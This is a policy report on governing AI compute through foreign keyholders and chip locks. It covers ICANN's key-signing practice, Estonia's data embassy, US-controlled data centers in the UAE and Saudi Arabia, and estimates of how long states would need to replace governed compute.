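Davies, who runs the service, explains that its main purpose is to prevent undetected access. If someone misused the root key, ICANN could replace it, but this is slow because computers all over the world have to be set to trust the new key. IANA published the latest replacement in January 2025 and scheduled the changeover for October 11, 2026, although it would presumably move faster in an emergency. Detecting misuse helps because a root key loses its value once others stop trusting it, but a government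 that has taken over an AI cluster can keep using the chips whether or not anyone trusts it.

Distant keyholders may also be unable to travel in an emergency. In April 2020 the pandemic kept most of the volunteers from travelling, so four of them sent their credentials to staff in the Los Angeles area. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes how the staff then held the ceremony with the volunteers watching remotely, and made nine months of signatures instead of three. Both measures were sensible in a pandemic, but they would help a coercive host, which could gain the foreign keyholders' credentials or their advance approval for most of a year's work. A scheme for AI compute needs a different plan for emergencies, such as substitute keyholders in other foreign countries.

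Both sites are in the United States partly because of a contract. ICANN's draft *Naming Function Agreement* (2016) required the operator to be a California nonprofit that was American-owned or operated entirely within the United States. In *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, Hawker (2025) proposes changing the contract and moving one site to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland, to protect it from political instability. A site abroad would help the internet keep working if the United States interfered with the other site, but it would not stop the United States from using the equipment in Virginia. To prevent that, the secret needed to sign would have to stay abroad with the keyholders.

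### Estonia's data embassy

CircleID's *Public Interest and Root* points out that no treaty gives other countries rights over the internet's root, which depends on private contracts and California law. Estonia obtained much stronger legal protection for its own records through a 2017 treaty with Luxembourg, which lets it keep copies of essential databases, including its land and population registers, in a Luxembourg government data center. With these copies, Estonia could continue to function if an invasion or cyberattack destroyed its systems at home.

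Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg makes the Estonian premises there inviolable. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, and its courts cannot order a search or seizure of the equipment. People call the site a data embassy, although it has no diplomats and depends on this treaty rather than the ordinary law on embassies.

A treaty like this could protect foreign-owned chips or a keyholder's signing device. It would remove the host's usual legal powers to seize them, so its officials could not present a seizure as routine law enforcement. It could also protect a keyholder from the country where they live. A Canadian keyholder might keep a device in Luxembourg under a treaty that forbids its authorities to touch the device, though Canada could still order the keyholder to use it.

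Legal immunity does not physically prevent the host state's police from entering. In April 2024, police in Ecuador raided Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president who had taken refuge there. Mexico cut diplomatic relations, but Ecuador kept the prisoner. A government could also gain a great deal from an AI cluster, while Luxembourg has little to gain from Estonia's land register. Immunity would therefore be most useful for a signing device in a small country that has no use for the cluster.

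### The case against a foreign veto

Governments exist in large part to protect their people, and voters can remove those that do it badly. If foreign keyholders can stop a government from using AI during a war, people may die because of a decision by someone they never elected and cannot dismiss. The keyholders might live in a safe country and suffer none of the consequences. Few governments would accept a foreign veto over their use of ammunition or fighter jets, and it is hard to see why they should accept one over a technology that may matter more.

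Even friendly governments use such powers for their own purposes. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany give Ukraine 12,400 Swiss-made anti-aircraft rounds, because Swiss law restricted arms exports to countries at war. Germany had to arrange new production, and the first deliveries came in September 2023. In March 2025 the United States, seeking a concession, stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and resumed after Ukraine agreed to support a ceasefire.

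A foreign keyholder's government might make the decision for it. A keyholder in Berlin is beyond the reach of American courts but has to obey German ones, and the German government could order it to refuse approval until the United States changed its trade policy. An enemy could also shut down a country's military computing without attacking that country, by threatening the keyholders, cutting their communications or killing them. If keyholders need to know what a run is for, a government has to reveal its military plans to foreigners whose own intelligence agencies will want to see them.

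Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand individual vetoes, since the others could otherwise jointly restrict the chips or models that one of them relies on. But these vetoes make shared rules harder to change, and they let the member most willing to take risks block a new restriction.

For urgent military uses, this objection seems close to decisive. A great power would almost certainly refuse foreign keyholders if it could, and if it accepted them in peacetime, its generals would probably look for a way around them. The case for foreign keyholders is stronger where delay does less harm, or where the state gets something comparable in return.

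### Reciprocity and narrower vetoes

Two states could hold keys to each other's clusters, so that each gives up some freedom but can stop a dangerous run by its rival. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might rarely use such a veto but rely on it in negotiations, for example to persuade a leading country to slow down or share its technology. The leading country has less reason to agree, because it gives up more. It would prefer to promise only that its AI will not threaten other countries' security, while continuing to develop it.

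Whether a reciprocal arrangement would last depends on what each side expects from breaking it. Suppose a state values the current balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If it breaks the agreement first, it has a 75% chance of winning unless a catastrophe happens. With a chance of catastrophe c, breaking the agreement is worth

(1 − c) × 0.75 × 1.5.

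This falls below 1 when c is more than about 11%. In Aarne and Petrie's own model, a 10% risk may similarly be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. But if a leader values winning at 2 instead of 1.5, the risk has to exceed 33%.

Locks can also make an agreement less stable. If two states only inspect each other's data centers and one starts cheating, the other can respond at once with its own chips. If both have locked chips and one has secretly learned to defeat its locks, the other may need months to unlock its own. Aarne and Petrie therefore think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than those based on binding rules. This may not hold where someone could gain a decisive advantage or cause catastrophic damage before others had time to respond. States that use foreign keys could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance to unlock one another's chips after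 proof of cheating.

A veto could also cover only certain uses. The Thor agreement left Britain free to use its own bombers with British weapons, and Murphy and Dean listed which forces needed a joint decision. The host might similarly need foreign keyholders' approval only for training runs above a certain size, and could run existing models for air defense or cybersecurity without it. Aarne and Petrie consider a version in which the veto applies to chips for AI research and development, while chips for running finished models are subject to fixed rules that exclude such research.

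This addresses the most serious part of the military objection, because a government rarely needs to start a months-long training run in the middle of an attack. But it leaves the keyholders with less control. A government could misuse a model that the keyholders approved for another purpose, and chips can't reliably detect how someone will use the results of a computation. The arrangement would also fail if the government could train models on large numbers of unrestricted chips.

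### What a state can gain by binding itself

A government may benefit from being unable to break its word. The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this happened in England after the revolution of 1688. Parliament gained control over taxes and spending, so lenders had less reason to fear that the king would refuse to repay them. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, and the state could afford a long war with France. Later historians have disputed how quickly interest rates fell, but the basic argument applies to AI, where other countries may contribute more to a powerful project if its host cannot take it over.

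Belfield suggests that a project run by the United States and its allies could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single state or large technology companies. Access to advanced chips would be a reason to join. MacAskill says the United States might get money, skilled researchers, and secure supplies of chips and chipmaking equipment from its partners. Some partners could also threaten to withhold that equipment if the United States tried to develop AGI alone. He thinks they would bargain better if they formed a coalition before approaching Washington.

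A state that binds itself may also be safer. A country with a strong military that is falling behind in AI might attack before its rival becomes too powerful, and Aarne and Petrie argue that a lasting say over the technology would give it less reason to attack. The guarantee would not have to be permanent. A state that could make its own chips might gradually leave the arrangement by producing ungoverned ones, but other states would have time to notice and react.

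These gains depend on other countries believing that the locks work. If the host could remove them with a firmware update, its partners would have little to rely on except its promise not to, and they would invest less. A host that wants their money and chipmaking equipment therefore has a reason to let foreign engineers inspect the locks, even though its military would probably prefer weaker ones.

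## US-controlled AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest AI data centers outside the United States. They provide the land, the electricity and much of the money, but the chips are American, and the US government sets the conditions for supplying them. This is the closest working example of one country having power over AI compute located in another. It is not multi-keyholder control, because the conditions give leverage to only one foreign government and the chips need no one's signature to run once they reach the Gulf.

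### Who owns, builds and runs the sites

The main Emirati project is a campus in Abu Dhabi that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts and a consortium led by the Emirati AI company G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

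The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. The partners announced in 2025 that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that in December 2026 Khazna, G42's data center company, finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and began commissioning them. The most important Gulf site has therefore barely started, and no dispute has yet tested who really controls it.

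Saudi Arabia is building mainly through Humain, an AI company that belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. The state oil company, Aramco, has a 49% stake, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts in all (Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026)), but what it has running or under construction is much smaller:

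- Chips from the American company AMD were serving customers by September 2026. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that a joint venture of Humain, AMD and Cisco aims for 1 gigawatt by 2030.
- Humain and a partner, DataVolt, have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
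- An expanded deal with Nvidia would add 84 megawatts, of which 50 would serve an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name.

| | Stargate UAE | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the local company | The UAE's national security adviser | The Saudi state |
| Who builds | G42, through Khazna | Humain and partners |
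| Who operates | OpenAI and Oracle, under the 2025 plan | Humain, alone or with partners |
| Status in late 2026 | 200 megawatts built, not yet in service | Some AMD chips in service, more sites under construction |
| Do new AI chips need a US license? | Not for G42, until April 2027, or for OpenAI and Oracle | Yes |

Who operates a site affects how much Washington can do. Washington can order OpenAI and Oracle to stop work in Abu Dhabi, but where Humain runs a site itself, it would have to pressure a Saudi state company.

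### Chips and the conditions on them

In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The radio station KFGO reported that 35,000 chips cost about $1 billion and that Humain planned to buy 600,000, so the approval covered about 6% of Humain's planned purchases.

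Neither government appears to have published how many chips have arrived. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Humain expects its additional 84 megawatts to power about 27,000 chips. At the same number of chips per megawatt, the first two buildings of Stargate UAE could power roughly 64,000.

The US government has said little about the security requirements, but an earlier rule suggests what they might include. The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Under the rule, Lennart Heim of RAND explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, foreign companies that wanted to build large clusters would have had to account for their chips twice a year, accept on-site inspections, and protect AI model weights against theft. They might also have had to prove their chips'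 location by measuring how long signals took to travel to and from them. These conditions mostly guard against smuggling and theft by outsiders, and would not shut down the chips if a host state openly took over a site.

In July 2026 the United States loosened its controls on the UAE considerably. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these recipients no longer need a license for advanced AI chips:

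- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license. Approved recipients remain subject to separate limits on who may use the chips and for what, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment.

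The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise. Under the rule, both are expected to become American companies by then and must reapply if they do not. In July G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story relayed by Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). American ownership would give Washington a stronger legal claim over G42, but Emirati police could still reach its buildings and most of its staff.

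The expiry date somewhat resembles a time-limited license, except that it applies to shipments rather than to the chips themselves. If the approval lapses, G42 will need a license to receive more hardware, but the hardware it already has will keep running.

The rule also seems to leave a gap. It requires a license to move chips from one user to another inside the UAE unless the new user is approved, and Emirati government agencies are approved. On a plain reading, if the UAE nationalized a cluster and gave it to its defense ministry, the transfer might not need an American license. The export rule was not written to prevent this, though the United States could still object on other grounds.

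Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's objection that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Warren also cited concerns that the technology could reach China. Whatever the reason for the rule easing exports, her complaint illustrates that when only one government holds leverage, a single administration can give it up. Under k-of-n authorization, the other keyholders could still refuse.

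### What each side can withhold

The United States can block new chip shipments and order American companies to withdraw their staff, end software support, refuse replacement parts, and cut off access to their AI models. A country that relied on those models for daily administration would feel their loss within hours. Reuters reports that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the Stargate UAE project will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models.

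The host governments control the land, power supply, police and courts. They can stop an American company's work by cutting its electricity, or detain its local employees, as Russian agents threatened to do to Google's. They also have capital that American companies want. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States and to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. According to the Federal Register, the UAE's direct investment in the United States is over $1 trillion. Washington also has military reasons to avoid a quarrel, because American troops use Al Dhafra Air Base, close to Stargate's UAE site.

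Some of what the hosts are building would keep its value without American help. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for chips that need about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies. The chips will be outdated within a few years, but the substations will last for decades, and Humain could use them to power chips from any country.

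Expanding a site resembles a 2-of-2 key arrangement, because the United States has to allow the chips and the host has to provide a place for them. Once the chips are installed, the host can physically run them alone if it has the staff and software, and American officials can only make that harder. Expiring licenses on the chips would change this. But if Washington held the only key for renewing them, the host would depend on one foreign government for every week of operation and would have good reason to refuse such licenses.

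### If the host seized a cluster

No government has seized an AI cluster of this kind, so the following account of a hypothetical seizure of Stargate UAE is inferred from what each side controls. It assumes that the site's first 200 megawatts are running.

**After one day**, police would hold the buildings and the chips. OpenAI and Oracle could cancel passwords from abroad, and could keep stored models unreadable if the decryption keys were outside the country. Well-prepared police would cut the network connection first, putting any model already loaded onto the chips at risk. Washington could suspend chip approvals almost immediately, since the July rule took effect without public comment, and it could freeze Emirati assets. The UAE would probably get little useful work from the hardware.

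**After one month**, local engineers could plausibly have the chips working again. They could erase the machines and install free software, along with existing copies of Nvidia's drivers, which don't need Nvidia's continuing permission. Running a published AI model would be much easier than training a new frontier model. The UAE has people with relevant experience, as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open models, in 2023. But the institute trained it on Amazon's cloud, where Amazon looked after the machines. Chips that needed weekly licenses would have stopped working about three weeks earlier.

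**After one year**, the lack of spare parts would be a nuisance but might not be crippling. Even if every chip or memory fault in Meta's Llama 3 cluster had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only around a tenth of its chips in a year. A failed cooling pump or network switch could do more harm because it can stop many chips, but the UAE could buy some of these parts elsewhere. The UAE's larger problem would be that the rest of the world had newer chips. It could ask China for replacements or try to smuggle them in.

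The American levers would therefore reduce what a host gained from a seizure, but would not prevent it from using the chips. They work mainly as a deterrent, which is strong at present because most of the project is unbuilt. If the UAE seized the site now, it would gain 200 megawatts and put the other 4,800 at risk. The deterrent will weaken once the campus is complete. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, in which a foreign investor has most influence before it builds and loses it as the host comes to possess a working asset. AI chips go out of date faster than mines or oil wells, so the host would keep needing new ones. That restores some of the American influence, but only over several years. A leader who wanted a cluster for a few months, for example to train one model for surveillance, might not care about getting new chips.

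### How much foreign compute American companies operate

The Gulf sites are part of a much larger pattern of American companies operating data centers abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these were large and accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of all investment.

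The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries during 2024. They used the AI search tool Perplexity, then Google and industry databases where Perplexity found nothing clear, and checked every entry by hand. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclose their chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

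The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. If American companies ran none of it, their share of the total would be 48%, and if they ran all of it, 84%. Among projects with a known operator, the American share is about 75%. China probably has many undisclosed data centers, and counting them would lower the American share. The researchers used the phrase "sovereign compute projects" in their standard question to Perplexity, so the sample may contain too many projects that governments advertise. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE and Humain were announced.

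Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate that the United States might have a legal claim over 76% of the world's computing power. They take another firm's estimate that 54% of capacity is inside the United States, and add 48% of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76.

The estimate combines two quite different samples, and the paper describes it as initial. The paper also distinguishes a legal claim from control, because a government may have the right to give an operator orders and still be unable to make anyone at a foreign site carry them out.

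The study matters for shared keys because two states can put pressure on the same operator. If Oracle held a key for a cluster in Abu Dhabi, the American government could compel the company and the Emirati police could threaten its staff there. Designers would have to assume that both governments could reach that key. Even if a scheme gave one key to each of nine American-run data centers in nine countries, all nine keys could be within the American government's reach.

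### Plans to tighten control from Washington

In March 2026 the Commerce Department was drafting rules that would require companies anywhere in the world to get American approval to buy advanced AI chips. Existing controls covered about 40 countries. Capacity's *Washington* (2026) reports that purchases of up to 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a fairly simple review. Buyers planning larger clusters would have needed clearance before applying for a license, and might have had to explain their business in detail or accept visits from American officials. Officials might still have revised or dropped the draft.

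It had not taken effect by July. The Federal Register notice shows, however, that a worldwide license requirement for some advanced chips already existed. The department chose to enforce it only for certain groups of countries, and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other places under arms embargoes. It could presumably enforce the requirement more widely by changing its guidance, without writing a new rule.

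Worldwide licensing would give the United States a say over most new AI clusters, including those run by foreign companies. A group of governments could use the same system to make expiring licenses a condition of every sale. But a country that distrusted Washington would have another reason to develop its own chips, and the licensing would not affect chips already delivered.

On November 20, 2026, President Trump said that American companies building AI data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". His reason was that "China will take all of them". He gave no details of how he would enforce this and said he had not yet told his own officials (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, calls the plan a ban, but companies willing to pay a tax could still build abroad.

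It is unclear how the tax would affect the Gulf. An Emirati company is building Stargate UAE, so the tax might not apply. But the July rule pushes G42 to become American. If G42 did so, it would be an American company building data centers abroad. Khazna reported progress on the campus less than three weeks after Trump spoke, and said it was preparing the next phase.

Keeping data centers in the United States would protect them from seizure by foreign governments. But it would put more of the world's AI compute under a single host state, the situation foreign keyholders are meant to guard against. Washington would also lose influence abroad, because other countries would build with local operators it cannot command. Richardson and colleagues instead recommend that American officials look for ways to keep American companies running data centers in strategic places.

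### Damage from the war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 has shown that a host country may be unable to protect a data center even when it wants to. After the United States and Israel struck Iran, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries where American forces are based. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

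In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its previously undisclosed location. Reuters reported no damage to the site. Six people familiar with the project said the UAE was revising its plans. Four of them said it would probably spread the 5-gigawatt campus over several locations, and that officials were considering air defenses and underground halls. The UAE might put the most sensitive facilities, including those with military data, inside mountains. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

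These changes make sense as a defense against Iranian missiles, but they would also make it harder for other countries to enforce an agreement on AI. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, and a cluster inside a mountain would be much harder for an outside power to destroy if its host broke the rules. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes gathering AI chips where other countries could monitor and destroy them. That would require hosts to leave the chips exposed, which a country that has just been bombed is unlikely to accept.

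War also makes network failures more likely. If an attack cut the links to keyholders abroad, short licenses could expire and an honest operator's chips could stop while hospitals and emergency services were relying on them. Longer licenses or stored approvals would make such a shutdown less likely, but would also give a host that seized the cluster more computing time.

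## How long a state needs to replace governed compute

A state that can neither get signatures nor unlock the chips it has seized can leave the governed cluster switched off and gather other chips. Its replacement time is how long it needs to assemble enough ungoverned compute for its purpose. This could be days for a government whose companies already own the chips, or years for one that has to smuggle them in. It depends on five things:

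- how much compute the purpose requires;
- how many ungoverned chips the state already has;
- what share of newly made chips it can get;
- how long it takes to find buildings and electricity for them;
- how long it takes to design a new chip, if every current design is locked.

### A formula for gathering chips

AI chips differ in performance, so Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. Nvidia's newer B300 counts as about 2.5, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76.

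Suppose the world has a stock of compute, S, that doubles every d months. After t months the stock will be S × 2<sup>t/d</sup>, so the chips added since the start will amount to S × (2<sup>t/d</sup> − 1). A state that receives a share s of these additions gathers s × S × (2<sup>t/d</sup> − 1). If it needs a fraction x of the original stock, it has enough when

s × (2<sup>t/d</sup> − 1) = x.

Solving for t gives the replacement time:

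t = d × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + x/s).

The logarithm is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to the number in brackets. Suppose the stock of chips doubles every 10 months and a state needs a fifth of today's stock. It needs 10 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.4), or about 5 months, if it gets half of all new chips, and 10 × log<sub>2</sub>(5), or about 23 months, if it gets a twentieth. Cutting the state's share of new chips by a factor of ten makes the wait less than five times as long, because the supply keeps growing.

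The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every 9 months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Using 9 for d shortens the two waits to about 4 and 21 months. Strictly, d should be the doubling time of the total stock, which has grown faster than sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which is a doubling every 7.5 months. The two rates should converge if sales keep growing at a steady pace. Some evidence suggests that sales growth is slowing further, but it is not statistically significant. Even if d rose to 12 months, the waits would be about 6 and 28 months, so the state's share matters much more than the exact growth rate.

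Chip production gives a rough idea of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If the stock doubles every 9 months, the chips added in a year make up about 60% of the total at the end of that year, which implies a stock of about 38 million from Nvidia alone. Other companies' chips would raise this, so the table uses a cautious round figure of 40 million, with the same doubling time. A fifth of that stock is 8 million, or seven times the compute in Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, and most purposes would require much less.

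| Share of new chips | Time to gather 100,000 H100-equivalents | Time to gather 1.1 million (one Colossus 2) | Time to gather 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | Under 2 days | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| 10% | 10 days | 3 months | 14 months |
| 1% | 3 months | 17 months | 40 months |
| 0.1% | 16 months | 44 months | 69 months |

The top two shares are real figures from Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares cover whole countries, so a government would have to outbid or overrule its own companies to get all of its country's compute.

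### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the state starts with no ungoverned chips. If it already has ungoverned chips equal to a fraction h of the world's stock, it needs only x − h more, and if h is at least x, it doesn't have to wait.

It also treats a chip as useful on the day it is sold. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, allow four months between sale and operation. The chips need a building with enough power and cooling, and ordinary data centers are a poor substitute because AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of capacity at 1 to 3.6 years. A state can build while it waits for chips, so the total is roughly the longer of the two waits plus a few months for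 installation. The shortest times in the table are therefore unrealistic unless the state already has suitable buildings. A state that seizes a cluster has one such building and could replace the locked chips there with unlocked ones.

Cost is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the data center cost $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 8 million H100-equivalents would cost nearly $260 billion, which few governments could spend on one project.

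The formula also holds the state's share, s, constant, although other governments may cut off its supply once they notice what it is doing. The share should include only chips that run without the keyholders' approval. If half of the chips a state bought needed that approval, s would be half of its share of purchases.

### If every current design is locked

If all new chips came with locks that nobody could remove, the useful share would be zero until the state obtained an unlocked design. Suppose this takes D months. By then the world's stock has grown to S × 2<sup>D/d</sup>, and the state can collect only the additions that come afterward. The total time becomes

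t = d × log<sub>2</sub>(2<sup>D/d</sup> + x/s).

In the earlier example, a state needs a fifth of today's stock. If the new design takes two years, about the interval between generations of AI chips, and d is 9 months, a state that can get half of the world's output needs about 25 months instead of 4. A state that can get a twentieth needs about 30 instead of 21. Universal locks would delay the best-supplied state most, because it loses two years in which it could have bought a great deal. After those two years, world output is so large that half of it fills the need within weeks.

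Two years may be an overestimate, though. A government with power over a chip designer could have the company's engineers remove the lock from an existing design, or restart production of an older chip that never had one. Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output allows five months from the start of manufacturing to a finished chip. With D at five months, the two waits fall to about 8 and 22 months, which is not much longer than with no locks. Locks would cause a long delay only if factories couldn't return to the old designs.

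Even this calculation assumes that factories will make the unlocked chip in the usual quantities. Whether they would depends on which government is asking.

### The United States

The United States has the most buying power and could most easily replace a single cluster. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, enough to fill a site of that size every 18 days.

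The US government might be able to buy or requisition computing time from large technology companies instead of waiting for new chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they still own that share, they have about 25 times as much compute as Colossus 2. A scheme that governed only Colossus 2 would barely slow a government that could use these companies' compute. The keyholders would have to govern most of the country's large clusters for replacement to take long enough to matter.

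If they did, and the government had to rely on new chips, it could not make them alone. TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins processors to their memory, for which Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. Two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. If Taiwan and South Korea refused to supply unlocked chips, the American share could fall from 72% to a few percent. With a 5% share, the United States would need about six months to gather another Colossus 2 and 21 months to gather 8 million H100-equivalents.

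That refusal would be hard to sustain, since both depend on American military protection. The American government can also pay for the chips, and any supplier that kept selling would profit from the others' refusal. The long estimates for the United States therefore describe the delay its suppliers could cause by acting together, which a lone supplier probably could not cause.

A state might need longer to replace data centers than chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) projects that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity by the end of 2026, but much of it is unsuitable for AI chips or already in use. Colossus 2 shows that a determined builder can work quickly. Its owner put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval to run them, according to Epoch AI. A government could instead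 waive its own permit rules.

### China

China has the most secure supply of ungoverned chips, because Chinese companies design and make their own and no foreign keyholder could put locks on them without Beijing's agreement. But the chips are weak and scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output and less than Colossus 2 alone holds.

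For Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye compared Colossus 2 with one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on the Huawei campus's roofs and estimated how much power the servers could use. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips had probably filled the buildings, and estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

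| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in operation (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,180 |
| Projected compute (H100-equivalents) | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

Horinger has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's compute. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range is only about 13% of Colossus 2. China would also need about two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing power, although it has plenty.

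Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* finds that the site's buildings take about two years on average to go from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, including about three months to install servers. Other projects in China have been faster, and Everlyn and colleagues describe 100 megawatts built in 12 months. China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers, so it is more likely to run short of chips than of data center space.

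In July, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a claim that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a much larger site, a 1-gigawatt data center with only Chinese chips, and had switched on part of it. At Horinger's computing power per megawatt, the full site would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than half of what Huawei will make in 2026, so the site will probably take a long time to fill.

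The formula underestimates how long China would need if foreign supplies stop, because China's output would not keep pace with the world's. High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Most of the rest use slower memory, a dwindling stockpile of foreign memory, or smuggled parts. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to reach only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone.

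Dividing by Huawei's 2026 rate of production gives a better estimate in this case. At that rate, China would need about 15 months to make as much compute as Colossus 2 has, and nine years to make 8 million H100-equivalents. This assumes that the government takes every chip Huawei makes. Other Chinese chip designers would add some compute, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

China could replace governed compute considerably sooner if foreign governments sold it chips. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Such a sale would undo years of delay unless the chips came with locks.

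China also has roughly 4 million H100-equivalents already, spread among many companies, if about a tenth of the world's stock is there. That figure may overstate their usefulness, because it counts only peak performance. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. A government would have less trouble running finished models, and Huawei designed one of its two 2026 chips specifically for part of that work.

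### A middle power

A country with neither Nvidia nor Huawei has to buy its AI chips from abroad. All countries except the United States and China have together received about 18% of AI compute since 2022, so 1% would be a good share for one of them. At that rate, a middle power could gather 100,000 H100-equivalents in about three months, but matching Colossus 2 would take about 17 months.

It would probably lose much of that share if it seized a governed cluster. The United States could refuse export licenses, as it could in the Gulf, and China might not be able to fill the gap. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded its supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). China could still supply a friendly government for political reasons, but that would leave fewer chips for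 Chinese companies.

If a middle power could get only a thousandth of the world's new chips, through smuggling or small purchases, it would need 16 months to gather 100,000 H100-equivalents and nearly four years to match Colossus 2. Delays this long could keep it from training a frontier model, since the first chips it bought would be several years old by the end.

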